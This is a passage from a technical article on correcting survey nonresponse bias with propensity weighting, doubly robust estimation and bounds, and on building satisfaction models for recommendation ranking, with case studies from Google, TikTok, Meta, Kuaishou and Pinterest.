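The first step splits the expectation in two, which is valid only if $o$ and $y$ are independent given $h$, that is, if the answers are missing at random. The second step cancels $\mathbb{E}[o\mid h]$ against $p(h)$, which are equal by definition. Averaging over all values of $h$ then gives the average of $y$ over all views. The proof also requires $p(h)$ to be above zero for every $h$. The same argument works for training a model, with the model's error on each answer in place of $y$.

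*Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) gives a shorter proof that treats each rating as fixed and gives every user–item pair its own propensity. The proof itself doesn't appear to need the missing-at-random assumption, because the true propensity could depend on the rating. But a platform needs the assumption to estimate propensities from its logs, because the logs don't contain the ratings of people who didn't answer.

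In this invented example, a platform sends 20,000 surveys, half to heavy users and half to light users. Among heavy users, 80% are satisfied and 3% answer. Among light users, 50% are satisfied and 1% answer. True satisfaction is therefore 65%. The last column of the table changes only the light users' response rates, to 1.5% for satisfied users and 0.5% for dissatisfied ones.

| | Heavy users | Light users, missing at random | Light users, missing not at random |
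|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Truly satisfied | 8,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Answers | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| Satisfied answers | 240 | 50 | 75 |

In the first case, the raw share is $(240+50)/400=72.5\%$, which is too high because heavy users supply three quarters of the answers. Weighting each heavy user's answer by $1/0.03$ and each light user's by $1/0.01$ gives

$$\frac{240/0.03+50/0.01}{20{,}000}=\frac{8{,}000+5{,}000}{20{,}000}=65\%$$

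which is the truth. In the second case, the same weights give

$$\frac{240/0.03+75/0.01}{20{,}000}=\frac{8{,}000+7{,}500}{20{,}000}=77.5\%$$

although true satisfaction is still 65%. The light users' overall response rate is still exactly 1%, so the platform has estimated the propensity for the group correctly and still gets the wrong answer. Nor can it find the mistake in its data. If 75% of light users really were satisfied and all of them answered at 1%, the platform would see the same 100 answers, 75 of them satisfied.

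How much the distortion harms a ranker depends on whether it varies between videos. If satisfied viewers were three times as likely to answer after every video, the estimated odds of satisfaction would all be three times too high, but the videos would stay in the right order. The order changes when some videos lose more of their bad reviews than others. If Priya gives up on the actor video in irritation and ignores the survey, the platform never receives her one-star rating, and the video looks better than it is.

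### Google's response model

Christakopoulou and colleagues applied this weighting to satisfaction models in 2020 and, as far as they knew, were the first to use it to correct response bias in this setting. Other online surveys had already used it. For example, *Why We Read Wikipedia* (2017) weighted readers' answers by propensities estimated from the site's request logs.

At Google, higher ratings were correlated with higher response rates. People who don't answer leave no rating, so this correlation presumably comes from comparing averages between groups of surveys. Such a comparison shows that groups that answer more are happier, as in the first case above, but not that happier people within a group are more likely to answer.

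The researchers trained one neural network with two outputs. Its inputs are features of the user (such as recent activity and favourite topics), the item (such as its age and popularity) and the context (such as the device and time of day). The first output predicts whether the user will answer a survey and is trained on every survey shown. The second predicts the rating and is trained only on answered surveys, with the error on each divided by the predicted probability of a response.

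At Google's 2% response rate, ignored surveys outnumbered answered ones by 49 to 1, which made the first output hard to train. The researchers discarded enough ignored surveys to make the two kinds equally common, then converted the predictions back to the true scale, so a predicted 50% became 2%. Training converged faster, and the model distinguished responders from nonresponders more accurately.

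Christakopoulou and colleagues also limited the weights to the range between the inverses of the 75th and 25th percentiles of predicted response. This clipping is heavy, since about half of the surveys fall outside that range and get the nearer limit as their weight. The clipping leaves some bias but makes the estimates more stable.

On held-out answers, the weighted model had lower error where the predicted response rate was low, and no higher error elsewhere. In an A/B test against an unweighted satisfaction model, unsatisfying engagement fell significantly overall. It fell most among users who seldom respond, and rose slightly in the group with the highest response rate (between 2.6% and 4.8%). The groups were random buckets of users sorted by their observed response rates, so some of these differences could be chance. Christakopoulou and colleagues don't define unsatisfying engagement.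 If the measure relies on survey answers, nonresponse could bias it too.

The method solves an easier causal problem than the one the paper describes. In the paper's diagram, hidden confounders, such as how much the user inherently likes the item, affect both the decision to respond and the rating. The paper calls the missing answers not missing at random, and says the ideal remedy would be an intervention that made everyone respond. It instead uses weights based on logged features, and says the estimate becomes unbiased when the propensities are accurate. But the estimate was 12.5 points too high even though the 1% propensity for light users was accurate.

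The method removes all the bias from who answers only if the logged features capture everything that influences both responding and rating. They probably capture much of this, such as general enthusiasm for the platform, but they can't capture a private reaction to one video. The offline test can't measure how much bias remains, because it uses only people who answered. The A/B result is better evidence that the weighting is useful, but much of the bias may still remain.

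### TikTok's survey-submit model

TikTok has published a similar system, with more numbers, in *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024). One of its two in-feed surveys asks whether the user liked a recent video, and the other asks whether a video is suitable for TikTok and, if not, why. A network with a separate output for each possible answer predicts the user's answers, and the ranker adds these predictions to its score.

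A second network, the survey-submit model, estimates the probability that someone who sees a given type of survey will submit it. One of its most important features is how many surveys the person has submitted before. Training then weights each answer by the inverse of the estimated probability.

The table shows the AUC of each version. The "improved network" adds components that, among other things, adjust its internal layers based on language, region and device.

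| Survey output | Baseline | Baseline, weighted | Improved network | Improved network, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.7416 | 0.7664 | 0.7720 | 0.7722 |
| Sexual content | 0.7531 | 0.7808 | 0.7956 | 0.7966 |
| Inappropriate content | 0.7846 | 0.7963 | 0.8040 | 0.8061 |

Weighting helps the baseline considerably but adds almost nothing to the improved network. A plausible explanation is that a better model already learns how satisfaction differs between groups of users, so giving rare groups more weight helps it less.

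Probability calibration improved too. The baseline's average prediction for sexual content was 14.7% too high, and weighting reduced the error to 2.3%. Among the quarter of users least likely to submit, the baseline's predictions were 74% too low, and the weighted model's were still 46% too low. Yu and colleagues conclude that weighting helps them model reluctant users, but these figures again come only from surveys with answers, so they include only the reluctant users who answered.

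In A/B tests, the weighted model reduced the share of answers reporting sexual content by 1.44% and inappropriate content by 3.53%. When the researchers also weighted the outcome, dividing weighted complaints by weighted answers, the rate of sexual-content complaints fell by 3.9%. This suggests that the improvement was larger among people who seldom answer, but the same survey-submit model supplies the weights for both training and evaluation, so an error in it would affect both.

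Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some people answer at random. Weighting can make this worse, because a random answer from someone who rarely responds gets one of the largest weights in the data.

### Fewer effective answers

Large weights make estimates noisier because a few answers then decide the result. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, a guide to Meta's open-source software for weighting surveys, measure the loss with an effective sample size, which comes from the statistician Leslie Kish:

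$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example, 300 answers have a weight of 33.3 and 100 have a weight of 100, so $n_{\text{eff}}=300$. The 400 weighted answers are about as precise as 300 unweighted ones. If light users answered at a rate of only 0.1%, they would give ten answers with a weight of 1,000 each, and the 310 weighted answers would be about as precise as 39 unweighted ones. The formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers, so it is only a guide.

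Clipping the weights recovers some of the precision. If the platform caps them at 50 and divides by their sum, the effective sample size rises from 300 to 386. The estimate becomes 70%, which is above the true 65% but closer to it than the raw 72.5%. With very few answers, a slightly biased estimate that is stable can be preferable to an unbiased one that varies widely.

Sarig and colleagues advise leaving out features that predict who responds but are unrelated to the answer, since they increase the variance without removing any bias. Their software also reduces the influence of features that barely predict response. Even so, *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) calls setting appropriate propensities a major remaining challenge for recommenders.

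### Covariate balancing

An ordinary propensity model aims to predict who responds, and small errors in it can produce badly wrong weights. Covariate balancing, which Kosuke Imai and Marc Ratkovic proposed, fits the propensities so that the weighted respondents also resemble the whole population. For each feature, the aim is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{o_i\,h_i}{p(h_i)}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_i$$

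If the average user joined four years ago, for example, the weighted respondents should also have joined four years ago on average.

Meta used this method for its survey about returning. Bakhshi and colleagues balanced the sample on age group, region, time on the platform, engagement and consumption, and they trimmed extreme propensities. After weighting, respondents and the target population differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations on every feature. This check is useful but covers only the features in the model. In the second case of the worked example, weighting exactly restores the fifty-fifty split between heavy and light users, but the estimate is still 12.5 points off.

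### Doubly robust estimation

A platform can also predict the missing answers and average the predictions, instead of weighting the answers it has. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) compares the two approaches for surveys inside a product. It notes that a regression can produce an estimate even for a subgroup in which nobody answered, whereas weighting can't because there are no answers to weight. But the accuracy of the regression's estimate depends on the quality of its model.

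Doubly robust estimation combines the two. With $m(h)$ as the predicted answer, it calculates

$$\hat\mu_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[m(h_i)+\frac{o_i\,\big(y_i-m(h_i)\big)}{p(h_i)}\right]$$

The first term is the prediction for every view. The second corrects it using the residuals, which are the actual answers minus the predicted ones. In the first case of the example, suppose the model correctly predicts 80% satisfaction for heavy users but predicts 70% for light users, which is 20 points too high. The average prediction is then 75%. The light users' residuals average −20 points, which after weighting lowers the total by 10 points to the correct 65%. If the predictions are right and the propensities are wrong, the residuals average zero in each group, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate.

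One of the two models therefore has to be right, and answers still have to be missing at random. In the second case, a model trained on light users' answers predicts 75%, the residuals average zero, and the estimate is again 77.5%.

*User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (Yildiz, Safyan and Harper, 2019) tested these methods on simulated A/B tests in which the change affected who answered but not how satisfied anyone was. The response rate was 15% with the change and 9% without it. Each simulation had 10,000 users. The table gives the average bias and the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points, first with the features that drive response and satisfaction, then with distorted versions of them.

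| Method | Bias, true features | Typical error | Bias, distorted features | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing respondents | 7.1 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 7.6 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 5.7 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.1 |
| Predicting answers | 0.1 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 |
| Doubly robust | −0.2 | 8.9 | 0.6 | 14.1 |
| Adversarial balancing | 2.8 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

Doubly robust estimation has very little bias, but with distorted features its typical error is almost twice that of making no correction. Adversarial balancing, which looks for weights that make respondents hard for a classifier to distinguish from everyone else, has the lowest typical error in both cases. These results come from one simulated setting with a few hundred answers per group, so the ranking may not hold for a platform with millions. They do show that a method with little bias can be a poor choice for a small survey.

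### When the answer affects who responds

None of these methods can correct for answer-dependent nonresponse, because the platform can't detect it from the logs alone. The platform needs either more information or an assumption about how users' answers relate to whether they respond.

Randomised prompts can provide some of that information. A platform could show a larger survey box, or offer a small reward, to randomly chosen users. These users should resemble the rest, so if nonresponse causes no bias, the two groups' average answers should match. Suppose there are equal numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied light users, and the larger box raises response from 1.5% to 2% among the satisfied and from 0.5% to 1% among the dissatisfied. The satisfied share of answers then falls from 75% to 67%. But if the box doubles both rates, the share stays at 75% and the test misses the bias. A difference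 between the groups is therefore strong evidence of bias, but matching averages do little to rule it out.

Dutz and colleagues ran such a test on the Norwegian survey, for which they also had administrative records on the whole population, and found substantial bias. Adjusting for many observable characteristics barely reduced the differences between participants and nonparticipants, and some common reweighting methods made the bias worse. Larger incentives raised participation, but the extra participants were even less like the nonparticipants than the original participants were. The research centre J-PAL, which had advised reducing bias by raising response in a subsample and weighting it up, revised its guidance in light of the study.

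Researchers can also use random prompts to estimate a correction, following the economist James Heckman. Stronger prompts bring in more reluctant people, which shifts the average answer, and a model extrapolates that shift to people who never answer. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) does this with a survey that 3.33% of 131,672 academics completed. The method assumes that the prompts change who answers but not what they say, which is doubtful if a reward puts people in a good mood. The model also has to extrapolate far beyond the people who answer. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), incentives and two reminders together raised completion from about 1.9% to 4.5%, so even the strongest prompts left more than 95% of people unobserved.

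Another option is to ask nonresponders again. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2025) studied a postal survey about the 2020 US election. Turnout was 87.9% among people who answered the first request and 81.9% among those who answered the second. To match the official figures, turnout among those who never answered must have been about 42.4%. The method assumes that, among people with the same characteristics, having voted changes the odds of responding by the same factor in both rounds. This assumption can't be tested with the data, but the resulting estimates were very close to official turnout.

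For a yes-or-no question, two rounds produce four numbers, the counts of yes and no answers in each round. The unknowns are the true share of yes, the response rate in each round among people who would say no, and the factor linking the answer to response. If that factor is the same in both rounds, there are four unknowns and the four numbers can determine them. A factor that differs between rounds adds a fifth unknown, and the four numbers are then too few to determine them all.

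This would be hard to copy in a feed. The postal survey had a 48.3% response rate, so the first round removed many of the willing respondents and left a visibly different group for the second. Among the light users in the example, the first round removes only 1% of people. If the response rates stayed the same, the satisfied share of answers would fall from 75% to 74.8% in the second round. Reliably detecting such a small change would take roughly 800,000 answers per round, or about 80 million surveys sent.

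A platform that can't identify the true figure can still put bounds on it. The safest lower bound assumes that everyone who didn't answer was dissatisfied, and the safest upper bound assumes that they were all satisfied. In the second case of the example, 315 of 20,000 people gave a satisfied answer and 19,600 gave none, so true satisfaction is between 1.6% and 99.6%. These bounds are valid but too wide to help choose between rankings.

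Narrower bounds require an assumption about the people who didn't answer. Suppose the platform assumes that, within each group, satisfied users are between one and three times as likely to answer as dissatisfied ones. True satisfaction is then between 53.6% and 77.5%, a range that includes the actual 65%. If satisfied users could be as little as a third as likely to answer, the upper limit rises to 91.2%. Such assumptions need care, since Dutz and colleagues found that even seemingly weak ones could lead to severely wrong conclusions about the population. The calculation still shows how strong the link between opinion and response would have to be to reverse a decision, such as which of two rankings to launch.

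## Predicting answers for items nobody was asked about

Weighting can correct an average, but it can't predict a particular viewer's answer about a particular video. Priya can't have answered a survey about a video she hasn't seen yet, and usually nobody else has answered one about it either. Platforms therefore train a satisfaction model on survey answers to predict how a user would have answered about an item.

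### Training the model

The first step is to turn answers into labels. *On YouTube's recommendation system* describes a survey in which users rate videos from one to five stars. YouTube counts the time spent on a video as valuable only if the rating is four or five. TikTok's satisfaction survey offers "like", "don't like" and a neutral answer. Yu and colleagues label "don't like" as 1 and the other two as 0, so their model predicts dislike.

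The model can only use features that are available before the user watches the video, because that is when the ranker uses the prediction. It can't use how long this user watched this video, even though watch time helps predict satisfaction. It can use the user's history, the video's topic and age, other people's reactions to it, and predictions of what this user will do.

Training then adjusts the model to minimise a loss. The usual choice for two-way labels is

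$$L=-\sum_i v_i\Big[y_i\log\hat p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-\hat p_i)\Big]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a satisfied answer, $\hat p_i$ is the predicted probability of one, and $v_i$ is the weight that corrects for who answers. Confident mistakes cost the most. If the user was satisfied, a prediction of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while a prediction of 0.1 adds 2.30.

This loss also favours calibrated probabilities. If a share $q$ of the views with some set of features would get a satisfied answer, their average loss is $-q\log\hat p-(1-q)\log(1-\hat p)$, which is smallest when $\hat p=q$. Real models fall short of this because they have limited data and flexibility, so platforms check how well calibrated their models are. Yu and colleagues divide the average prediction by the actual rate and subtract 1, so a perfect score is zero. Their first model overstated dislikes by 6.2%, and the version with propensity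 weights understated them by 5.0%.

TikTok's weighted model for reports of sexual content was nearly right on average, but its predicted probabilities were far too low for the quarter of users least likely to submit a survey and 25% too high for the next quarter of users. A platform that relies on such probabilities should therefore check them separately for different kinds of users and videos.

The last step is to test the model on answers it wasn't trained on. YouTube holds back some survey responses and compares them with the predictions. The result depends on which answers a platform holds back. If it picks them at random, the test set will include videos that also have answers in the training set. Holding back every answer about certain videos better tests how the model will do on videos nobody was asked about.

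The test should also measure whether the model can rank videos for one person, since that is what a ranker has to do. The usual AUC doesn't measure this. In the earlier example, 80% of heavy users and 50% of light users are satisfied. A model that predicts 0.8 for every heavy user and 0.5 for every light user, whatever the video, gets an AUC of 0.66 even though it can't rank any two videos for the same person.

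Yu and colleagues wanted to calculate AUC within each user and average the results, but too few people had answered surveys about several videos. They instead used denser feedback, testing the satisfaction model against likes, shares and favourites, and the other models against dislikes and reports. By this measure, their final satisfaction model scored 0.717, compared with 0.700 for the baseline. The substitute is sensible given the data, but it tests a survey model against engagement, which the surveys were supposed to improve on.

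### Binary, ordinal and pairwise targets

A binary target is simple and gives a probability, but it discards differences between answers on the same side of the threshold. If four stars or more counts as positive, a video that everyone rates four is treated the same as one that everyone rates five. This loss of information is serious on platforms where most answers are fours and fives.

Neutral answers are also difficult to handle, because they must be grouped with one side or left out. TikTok groups them with the likes. Li and colleagues included an "uncertain" option in Kuaishou's newer survey to reduce the noise from forced choices. Leaving neutral answers out, as Bakhshi and colleagues did for Meta's return question, changes what the model's output means. If 40 of 100 viewers would say they are likely to return, 20 would say unlikely and 40 would be neutral, the model should predict 40/60,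 or 67%, although only 40% of viewers would give a positive answer.

An ordinal target keeps all the answers in order. One common version gives each user and video a single score $f(u,i)$ and learns a threshold $\theta_k$ for each answer:

$$P(y\ge k)=\sigma\big(f(u,i)-\theta_k\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the threshold is 0 for at least four stars and 1.5 for five. A video with a score of 1 has a 73% chance of at least four stars and a 38% chance of five. For a video with a score of 2, the chances are 88% and 62%. The step from one star to two need not be as large as the step from four to five. However, a single score can't distinguish a video that gets mostly ones and fives from one that gets mostly threes, so this version loses information about how much viewers of similar videos disagree.

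A pairwise target uses only which of two items got the better answer. The model learns a score for each item so that

$$P(i\succ j)=\sigma\big(f(i)-f(j)\big)$$

Li and colleagues use a loss of this kind because ranking depends mainly on relative order. However, the model learns nothing about the level of satisfaction. If two videos score 0.2 and 1.2, the second has a 73% chance of being better, and the chance is the same if they score 5.2 and 6.2. The scores therefore can't show whether either video is worth recommending, and a platform that wants probabilities of satisfaction has to fit them separately.

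Comparing two answers from the same person cancels out how generously that person rates, but few people answer often enough to provide such pairs. Pairs from different people are much easier to find, but a higher rating may then reflect a more generous viewer rather than a better video.

### Extra weight for dissatisfied answers

Dissatisfied answers are usually the minority, but they are often the ones a platform most wants to predict. If 90% of answers are positive, a model can be right 90% of the time by predicting satisfaction for everything. Developers therefore often count each dissatisfied answer several times in the loss, so that a model with limited capacity uses more of it to recognise what those answers have in common.

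The extra weight distorts the probabilities. If each negative counts $w$ times, the average loss for views with a true satisfied share $q$ becomes

$$-q\log p-w(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $p=q/\big(q+w(1-q)\big)$. Solving for $q$ gives the correction:

$$q=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}$$

With $w=3$, an output of 0.5 becomes $1.5/(1.5+0.5)=0.75$. The distortion isn't the same everywhere:

| True share satisfied | Output when negatives count three times |
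|---|---|
| 90% | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.10 |

The distortion doesn't change the order of the items, so it is harmless if a platform ranks by this output alone. It matters when the platform adds the output to other predictions, because it changes the gaps between items. The gap between items with a 90% and a 75% chance of a positive answer grows from 0.15 to 0.25, and the gap between items at 50% and 25% shrinks from 0.25 to 0.15. The distortion also matters when the platform uses a fixed threshold, as Meta does for the return question, where it demotes videos with a prediction below 0.38. If Meta's model had given negatives triple weight and nobody had corrected the output, a video with a 60% chance of a positive answer would have got 0.33 and been demoted.

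The same formula works when developers discard examples instead of repeating them. When Google kept about one in 49 ignored surveys for its response model, this had the same effect as setting $w=1/49$, and the formula turns a predicted 50% back into 2%. But developers shouldn't use it to undo propensity weights, which make respondents resemble everyone who could have answered. Removing their effect would bring back the bias.

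The correction is exact only if the model fits the weighted data well and all negatives have the same extra weight. A platform still needs to compare the corrected probabilities with held-out answers.

### Meta's interest model

Meta uses a satisfaction model called the User True Interest Survey model in Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. Meta picks viewing sessions at random and asks users how well the last video matched their interests, on a scale from one to five, collecting thousands of answers a day. It weights the answers to correct for sampling and nonresponse, then reduces them to two classes, though its account doesn't give the cut-off.

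Thousands of answers a day are far too few to train a large ranking network from scratch. Meta's main ranker already predicts many kinds of behaviour, so the interest model is a lightweight layer that only has to learn how to combine those predictions with new features describing the user's behaviour, the content and the user's interests.

Bakhshi and colleagues give the details of a similar model, the one for the return question. It is a logistic regression,

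$$\hat p(u,i)=\sigma\big(\mathbf w^\top\mathbf x(u,i)+b\big)$$

where $\mathbf x$ contains the ranker's predictions, engagement rates, facts about the video, the user's interactions with content and signs of negative feedback. Each input has one weight, and training penalises large weights so that the model doesn't fit noise. With a few dozen inputs, tens of thousands of answers are plenty.

Meta compared the interest model with the rule of thumb it had used before. According to the abstract in ACM RecSys' *Wednesday Poster Session*, such rules are based on users' past engagement with predefined clusters of interests and easily fall into a feedback loop with the ranker. For example, if Priya watches celebrity gossip, the system shows her more of it. She then engages with more of it, which counts under the rule as further evidence that gossip is her main interest.

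The comparison used three measures. Accuracy is the share of all answers that a method predicts correctly. Precision is the share of its predicted matches that users confirmed, and recall is the share of users' actual matches that it found.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier rule | 59.5% | 48.3% | 45.4% |
| Interest model | 71.5% | 63.2% | 66.1% |

These figures also reveal how many answers were positive. If $A$ is accuracy, $P$ precision and $R$ recall, the share of positive answers is

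$$b=\frac{1-A}{1-2R+R/P}$$

Both rows give about 39%, which suggests that Meta tested the two methods on the same answers or very similar ones. For every 1,000 answers, the predictions then divide up roughly as follows:

| | Earlier rule | Interest model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted match, user agreed | 178 | 260 |
| Predicted match, user disagreed | 191 | 151 |
| Predicted no match, user disagreed | 215 | 133 |
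| Predicted no match, user agreed | 416 | 456 |

The interest model is clearly better than the earlier rule, but that rule was a weak baseline. Predicting "no match" for every video would have been about 61% accurate, slightly better than the rule's 59.5%. Comparing the model with the main ranker's own predictions would have been a harder test of how much the survey answers add.

These figures measure how well each method predicts survey answers, not how many recommendations matched people's interests. Social Media Today reported that Meta's recommendations had achieved only "a 48.3% alignment with true user interests" and that the figure was now above 70%. But 48.3% is the earlier rule's precision, while the figure above 70% appears to be the new model's accuracy, so the comparison mixes two measures. About 39% of videos in the test got a positive answer, and predicting those answers more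 accurately does not change that share.

Meta measured the model's effect on users in the A/B test, which used the model in ranking and included over 10 million people. High survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34%. If the 5.4% is a relative change from a starting share of 39%, the share of high ratings would have risen to about 41%. That is a worthwhile gain for a single change, but much smaller than a jump from 48% to over 70%.

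These results are more informative than a rise in engagement alone because they include fresh survey answers. But the survey presumably asked about interests again, so they mainly show that the ranker got better at matching interests, which is what the model was trained to predict. Meta describes the model's output as the probability that a user is satisfied with a video, but a video can match a user's interests without satisfying them. Priya, for example, said the actor video matched her interests "a lot" but gave it one star.

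### Inheriting the ranker's blind spots

A light layer can recombine the ranker's predictions, but it can't recover a difference that is missing from them. Suppose the ranker predicts that Priya will watch six minutes of both the tap video and the actor video, with the same small chance of a like or comment for each. If those predictions are the only inputs, the layer must give both videos the same probability of satisfaction, whatever its weights and however many survey answers it is trained on. If half of such videos satisfy their viewers, its best prediction for both is 50%.

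The blind spot could be large, since answers to Meta's return question shared little information with any single engagement signal. But a combination of signals can be more informative than any one alone. Predictions can also contain information that an individual's behaviour doesn't. Hardly anyone reports a misleading video, but a predicted report rate of 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 50,000 is a useful warning sign even when the viewer would never report anything.

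The remedy is to add inputs that distinguish videos with similar engagement, such as what is said in them, whether the title is accurate, or why earlier viewers gave low ratings. YouTube asks people why they gave a video one, two, four or five stars. Meta says that whether a video matches someone's interests depends on sound, production style, mood and motivation as well as topic. A platform can look for missing inputs by grouping held-out survey answers by features the model doesn't use. If the model predicts that 50% of viewers will be satisfied with each of two kinds of video, but 70% are satisfied with one and 30% with the other, the feature that distinguishes them should be an input.

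The layer also depends on the ranker staying as it was during training. If a new version of the ranker predicts twice as many comments for the same videos, the old layer's predictions of survey answers will be wrong, so the platform has to refit the layer.

### SAQRec at Kuaishou

In *SAQRec*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested a different design at Kuaishou. Their satisfaction model starts from a trained recommendation model's embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent users and videos, and doesn't use the ranker's predictions.

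The researchers used one week of logs from 2023, covering 9,756 users who had answered questionnaires. The logs contain 6.48 million interactions with 381,150 videos, and 62,026 answers, of which 71% were positive. That is about one answer per 105 interactions, roughly a hundred times the rate for Kuaishou as a whole, because the researchers chose people who answer. Even so, at least five in six videos had no answer from any of these users.

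The researchers train two models before the recommender. The first, a propensity model, estimates the probability of observing an answer for a given user and video. They train the second, a satisfaction model, on the answered questionnaires with capped inverse propensity weights.

The embeddings stay frozen during this training. Otherwise, training would move the embeddings of only the few videos that have answers, and what the model learned might not carry over to the rest. With frozen embeddings, a video without answers gets a prediction similar to those for videos with similar embeddings. The drawback is a milder version of Meta's blind spot, because embeddings learned from clicks put two videos close together if they attract the same people, even if one of them disappoints those people.

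The selection correction also raises two doubts. First, the paper defines $o$ as whether the platform showed a questionnaire, but later treats it as whether the platform has an answer. Only the second definition accounts for users who ignore the questionnaire. Second, the satisfaction model learns only from users who gave at least one positive and one negative answer, which leaves out people who are always or never satisfied. The weights, as described, don't correct for this.

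The satisfaction model then imputes an answer for every interaction that lacks one. The recommender uses these imputed answers to sort each user's past clicks into nine groups by predicted satisfaction, so that a click on a disappointing video counts differently from a click on a good one. It also learns to predict the imputed answers alongside clicks. Another part of the recommender compares a user's clicks with the videos that the user actually called satisfying or unsatisfying.

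Imputation turns the 62,026 answers in these data into over six million labels, but all the information those labels contain about satisfaction comes from the original answers and the model's assumptions. The researchers saw a sign of this in training when they blended the imputed answers with the recommender's own predictions. They began blending after three passes through the data. Performance was worse when they started later, which they attribute to relying too much on the imputed answers.

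In the offline test, each model ranked the video a user clicked next against 99 random videos. The table shows how often the clicked video came first.

| Version | Next click ranked first |
|---|---|
| Best competing model | 33.7% |
| SAQRec without the part that uses real answers | 34.4% |
| SAQRec without propensity weights | 35.2% |
| SAQRec without satisfaction groups | 35.6% |
| SAQRec without imputed answers as labels | 35.7% |
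| Full SAQRec | 36.4% |

Every part helps, and the users' real answers help the most. But the test measures how well the system predicts clicks, and Zhang and colleagues point out that people often click on videos that don't satisfy them. Their second dataset has no questionnaires and uses likes and "hate" clicks instead.

In the seven-day A/B test on 10% of Kuaishou's main traffic, average watch time per user rose by 0.124%, and the ratio of positive to negative feedback rose by 0.333%. At Kuaishou, a 0.1% rise in watch time counts as significant. The reported results also didn't include survey answers. The better feedback ratio suggests that users were happier, but none of these results shows that the satisfaction model predicts satisfaction well.

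Li and colleagues provide some more direct evidence. They rebuilt SAQRec on a newer Kuaishou ranker and tested it on questionnaire answers. In one setting, it ranked a satisfying video first 46.9% of the time, compared with 43.8% for a version of the ranker that used the answers directly. In another setting, the figures were 48.1% and 47.0%. So imputation seems to help predict answers too, though by varying amounts.

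### Pinterest's 2.5 million pairs

Meta and Kuaishou collect scattered answers about many videos. In December 2025, Pinterest described the opposite approach for a model of visual quality. It collected at least ten ratings for each of 5,000 images and turned the ratings into about 2.5 million image pairs, so that the model could learn which image in each pair looks better.

The number of pairs makes the dataset sound bigger than it is. Any 5,000 images can form

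$$\frac{5{,}000\times4{,}999}{2}\approx12.5\text{ million}$$

pairs, and Pinterest used about a fifth of them. The average image therefore appears in 1,000 pairs. If its ten raters happened to be unusually harsh, the same error can affect all 1,000. Many pairs are also redundant, because if image A has a higher average than B, and B has a higher average than C, the result for A and C is already settled. The model has at least 50,000 ratings to learn from but only 5,000 images, and the number of images is what limits how well it can learn what makes a new image look good.

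The overlap can also spoil a held-out test. Suppose a platform sets aside a random fifth of the pairs. Almost every image in the test set will also appear in about 800 training pairs, so a model could score well by memorizing which images were rated highly. The platform can avoid this by setting aside images instead of pairs. If it holds back 1,000 of the 5,000 images, about 1.6 million pairs contain only training images and about 100,000 contain only test images. The other 800,000 mix the two and have to be left out. This test is smaller, but it measures how well the model performs on images absent from its training data.

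Ten ratings per image are still useful because they reduce noise. Suppose one person's rating typically differs from an image's true average by one star, and two images' true averages differ by half a star. With one rating each, the worse image scores higher about 36% of the time. With ten ratings each, this falls to about 13%.

Averaging works well here because visual quality is largely shared. Write a rating as

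$$r_{ui}=q_i+t_{ui}+e_{ui}$$

where $q_i$ is quality that everyone recognises, $t_{ui}$ is the user's personal taste and $e_{ui}$ is noise. Averaging over many people cancels most of the noise and, if the raters are typical users, most of the differences in taste, which leaves $q_i$. If a photo is blurred, it is blurred for everyone, and the disagreement between raters is mostly noise. A platform can then score the image once and use the score for all users.

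Averaging users' answers is a mistake when the platform wants to know their individual tastes. Suppose half of users would rate a heavy metal concert 5 and the other half would rate it 1, while everyone would rate a pleasant travel video 3.5. The concert's average is 3, so a ranker that uses averages shows everyone the travel video, for an average rating of 3.5. A ranker that predicts individual answers shows the concert to the fans and the travel video to the rest, for an average of 4.25. Averaging is especially unsuitable for Meta's question about interests, because a video can match one person's interests perfectly and another's not at all.

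Several ratings of the same item help a platform find out whether items have a shared quality to estimate. If people's ratings of one image vary almost as much as ratings of different images, there is little. The disagreement could be taste or noise, and the platform can separate them by asking some people about the same image twice. Someone with a real preference will give similar answers both times, while random answers will change.

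## Using predicted answers in ranking

A satisfaction model estimates $\hat p$, the probability that a user would be satisfied with a video. The platform still has to decide how much $\hat p$ should count. It can add $\hat p$ to the ranking score, multiply predicted engagement by it, or require it to meet a threshold. It can also leave the scoring formula unchanged and train the ranker on real or predicted survey answers.

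### Sums, products and thresholds

Suppose a platform is ranking three videos. The viewer will probably watch a celebrity mystery for ten minutes but be disappointed. A repair guide is short but very likely to satisfy, and a travel film falls between the two. The numbers are invented, and $E$ is the predicted watch time in minutes.

| Video | $E$ | $\hat p$ | Sum: $E+5\hat p$ | Product: $E\times\hat p$ | Threshold: $E$ if $\hat p>0.75$, otherwise 0 |
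|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery | 10 | 0.40 | 12.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Travel | 6 | 0.80 | 10.00 | 4.80 | 6 |
| Repair | 3 | 0.95 | 7.75 | 2.85 | 3 |

The sum ranks the mystery first, then travel, then repair. The product ranks travel first and the mystery second, with repair still last. The threshold also ranks travel first, but it ranks the mystery last.

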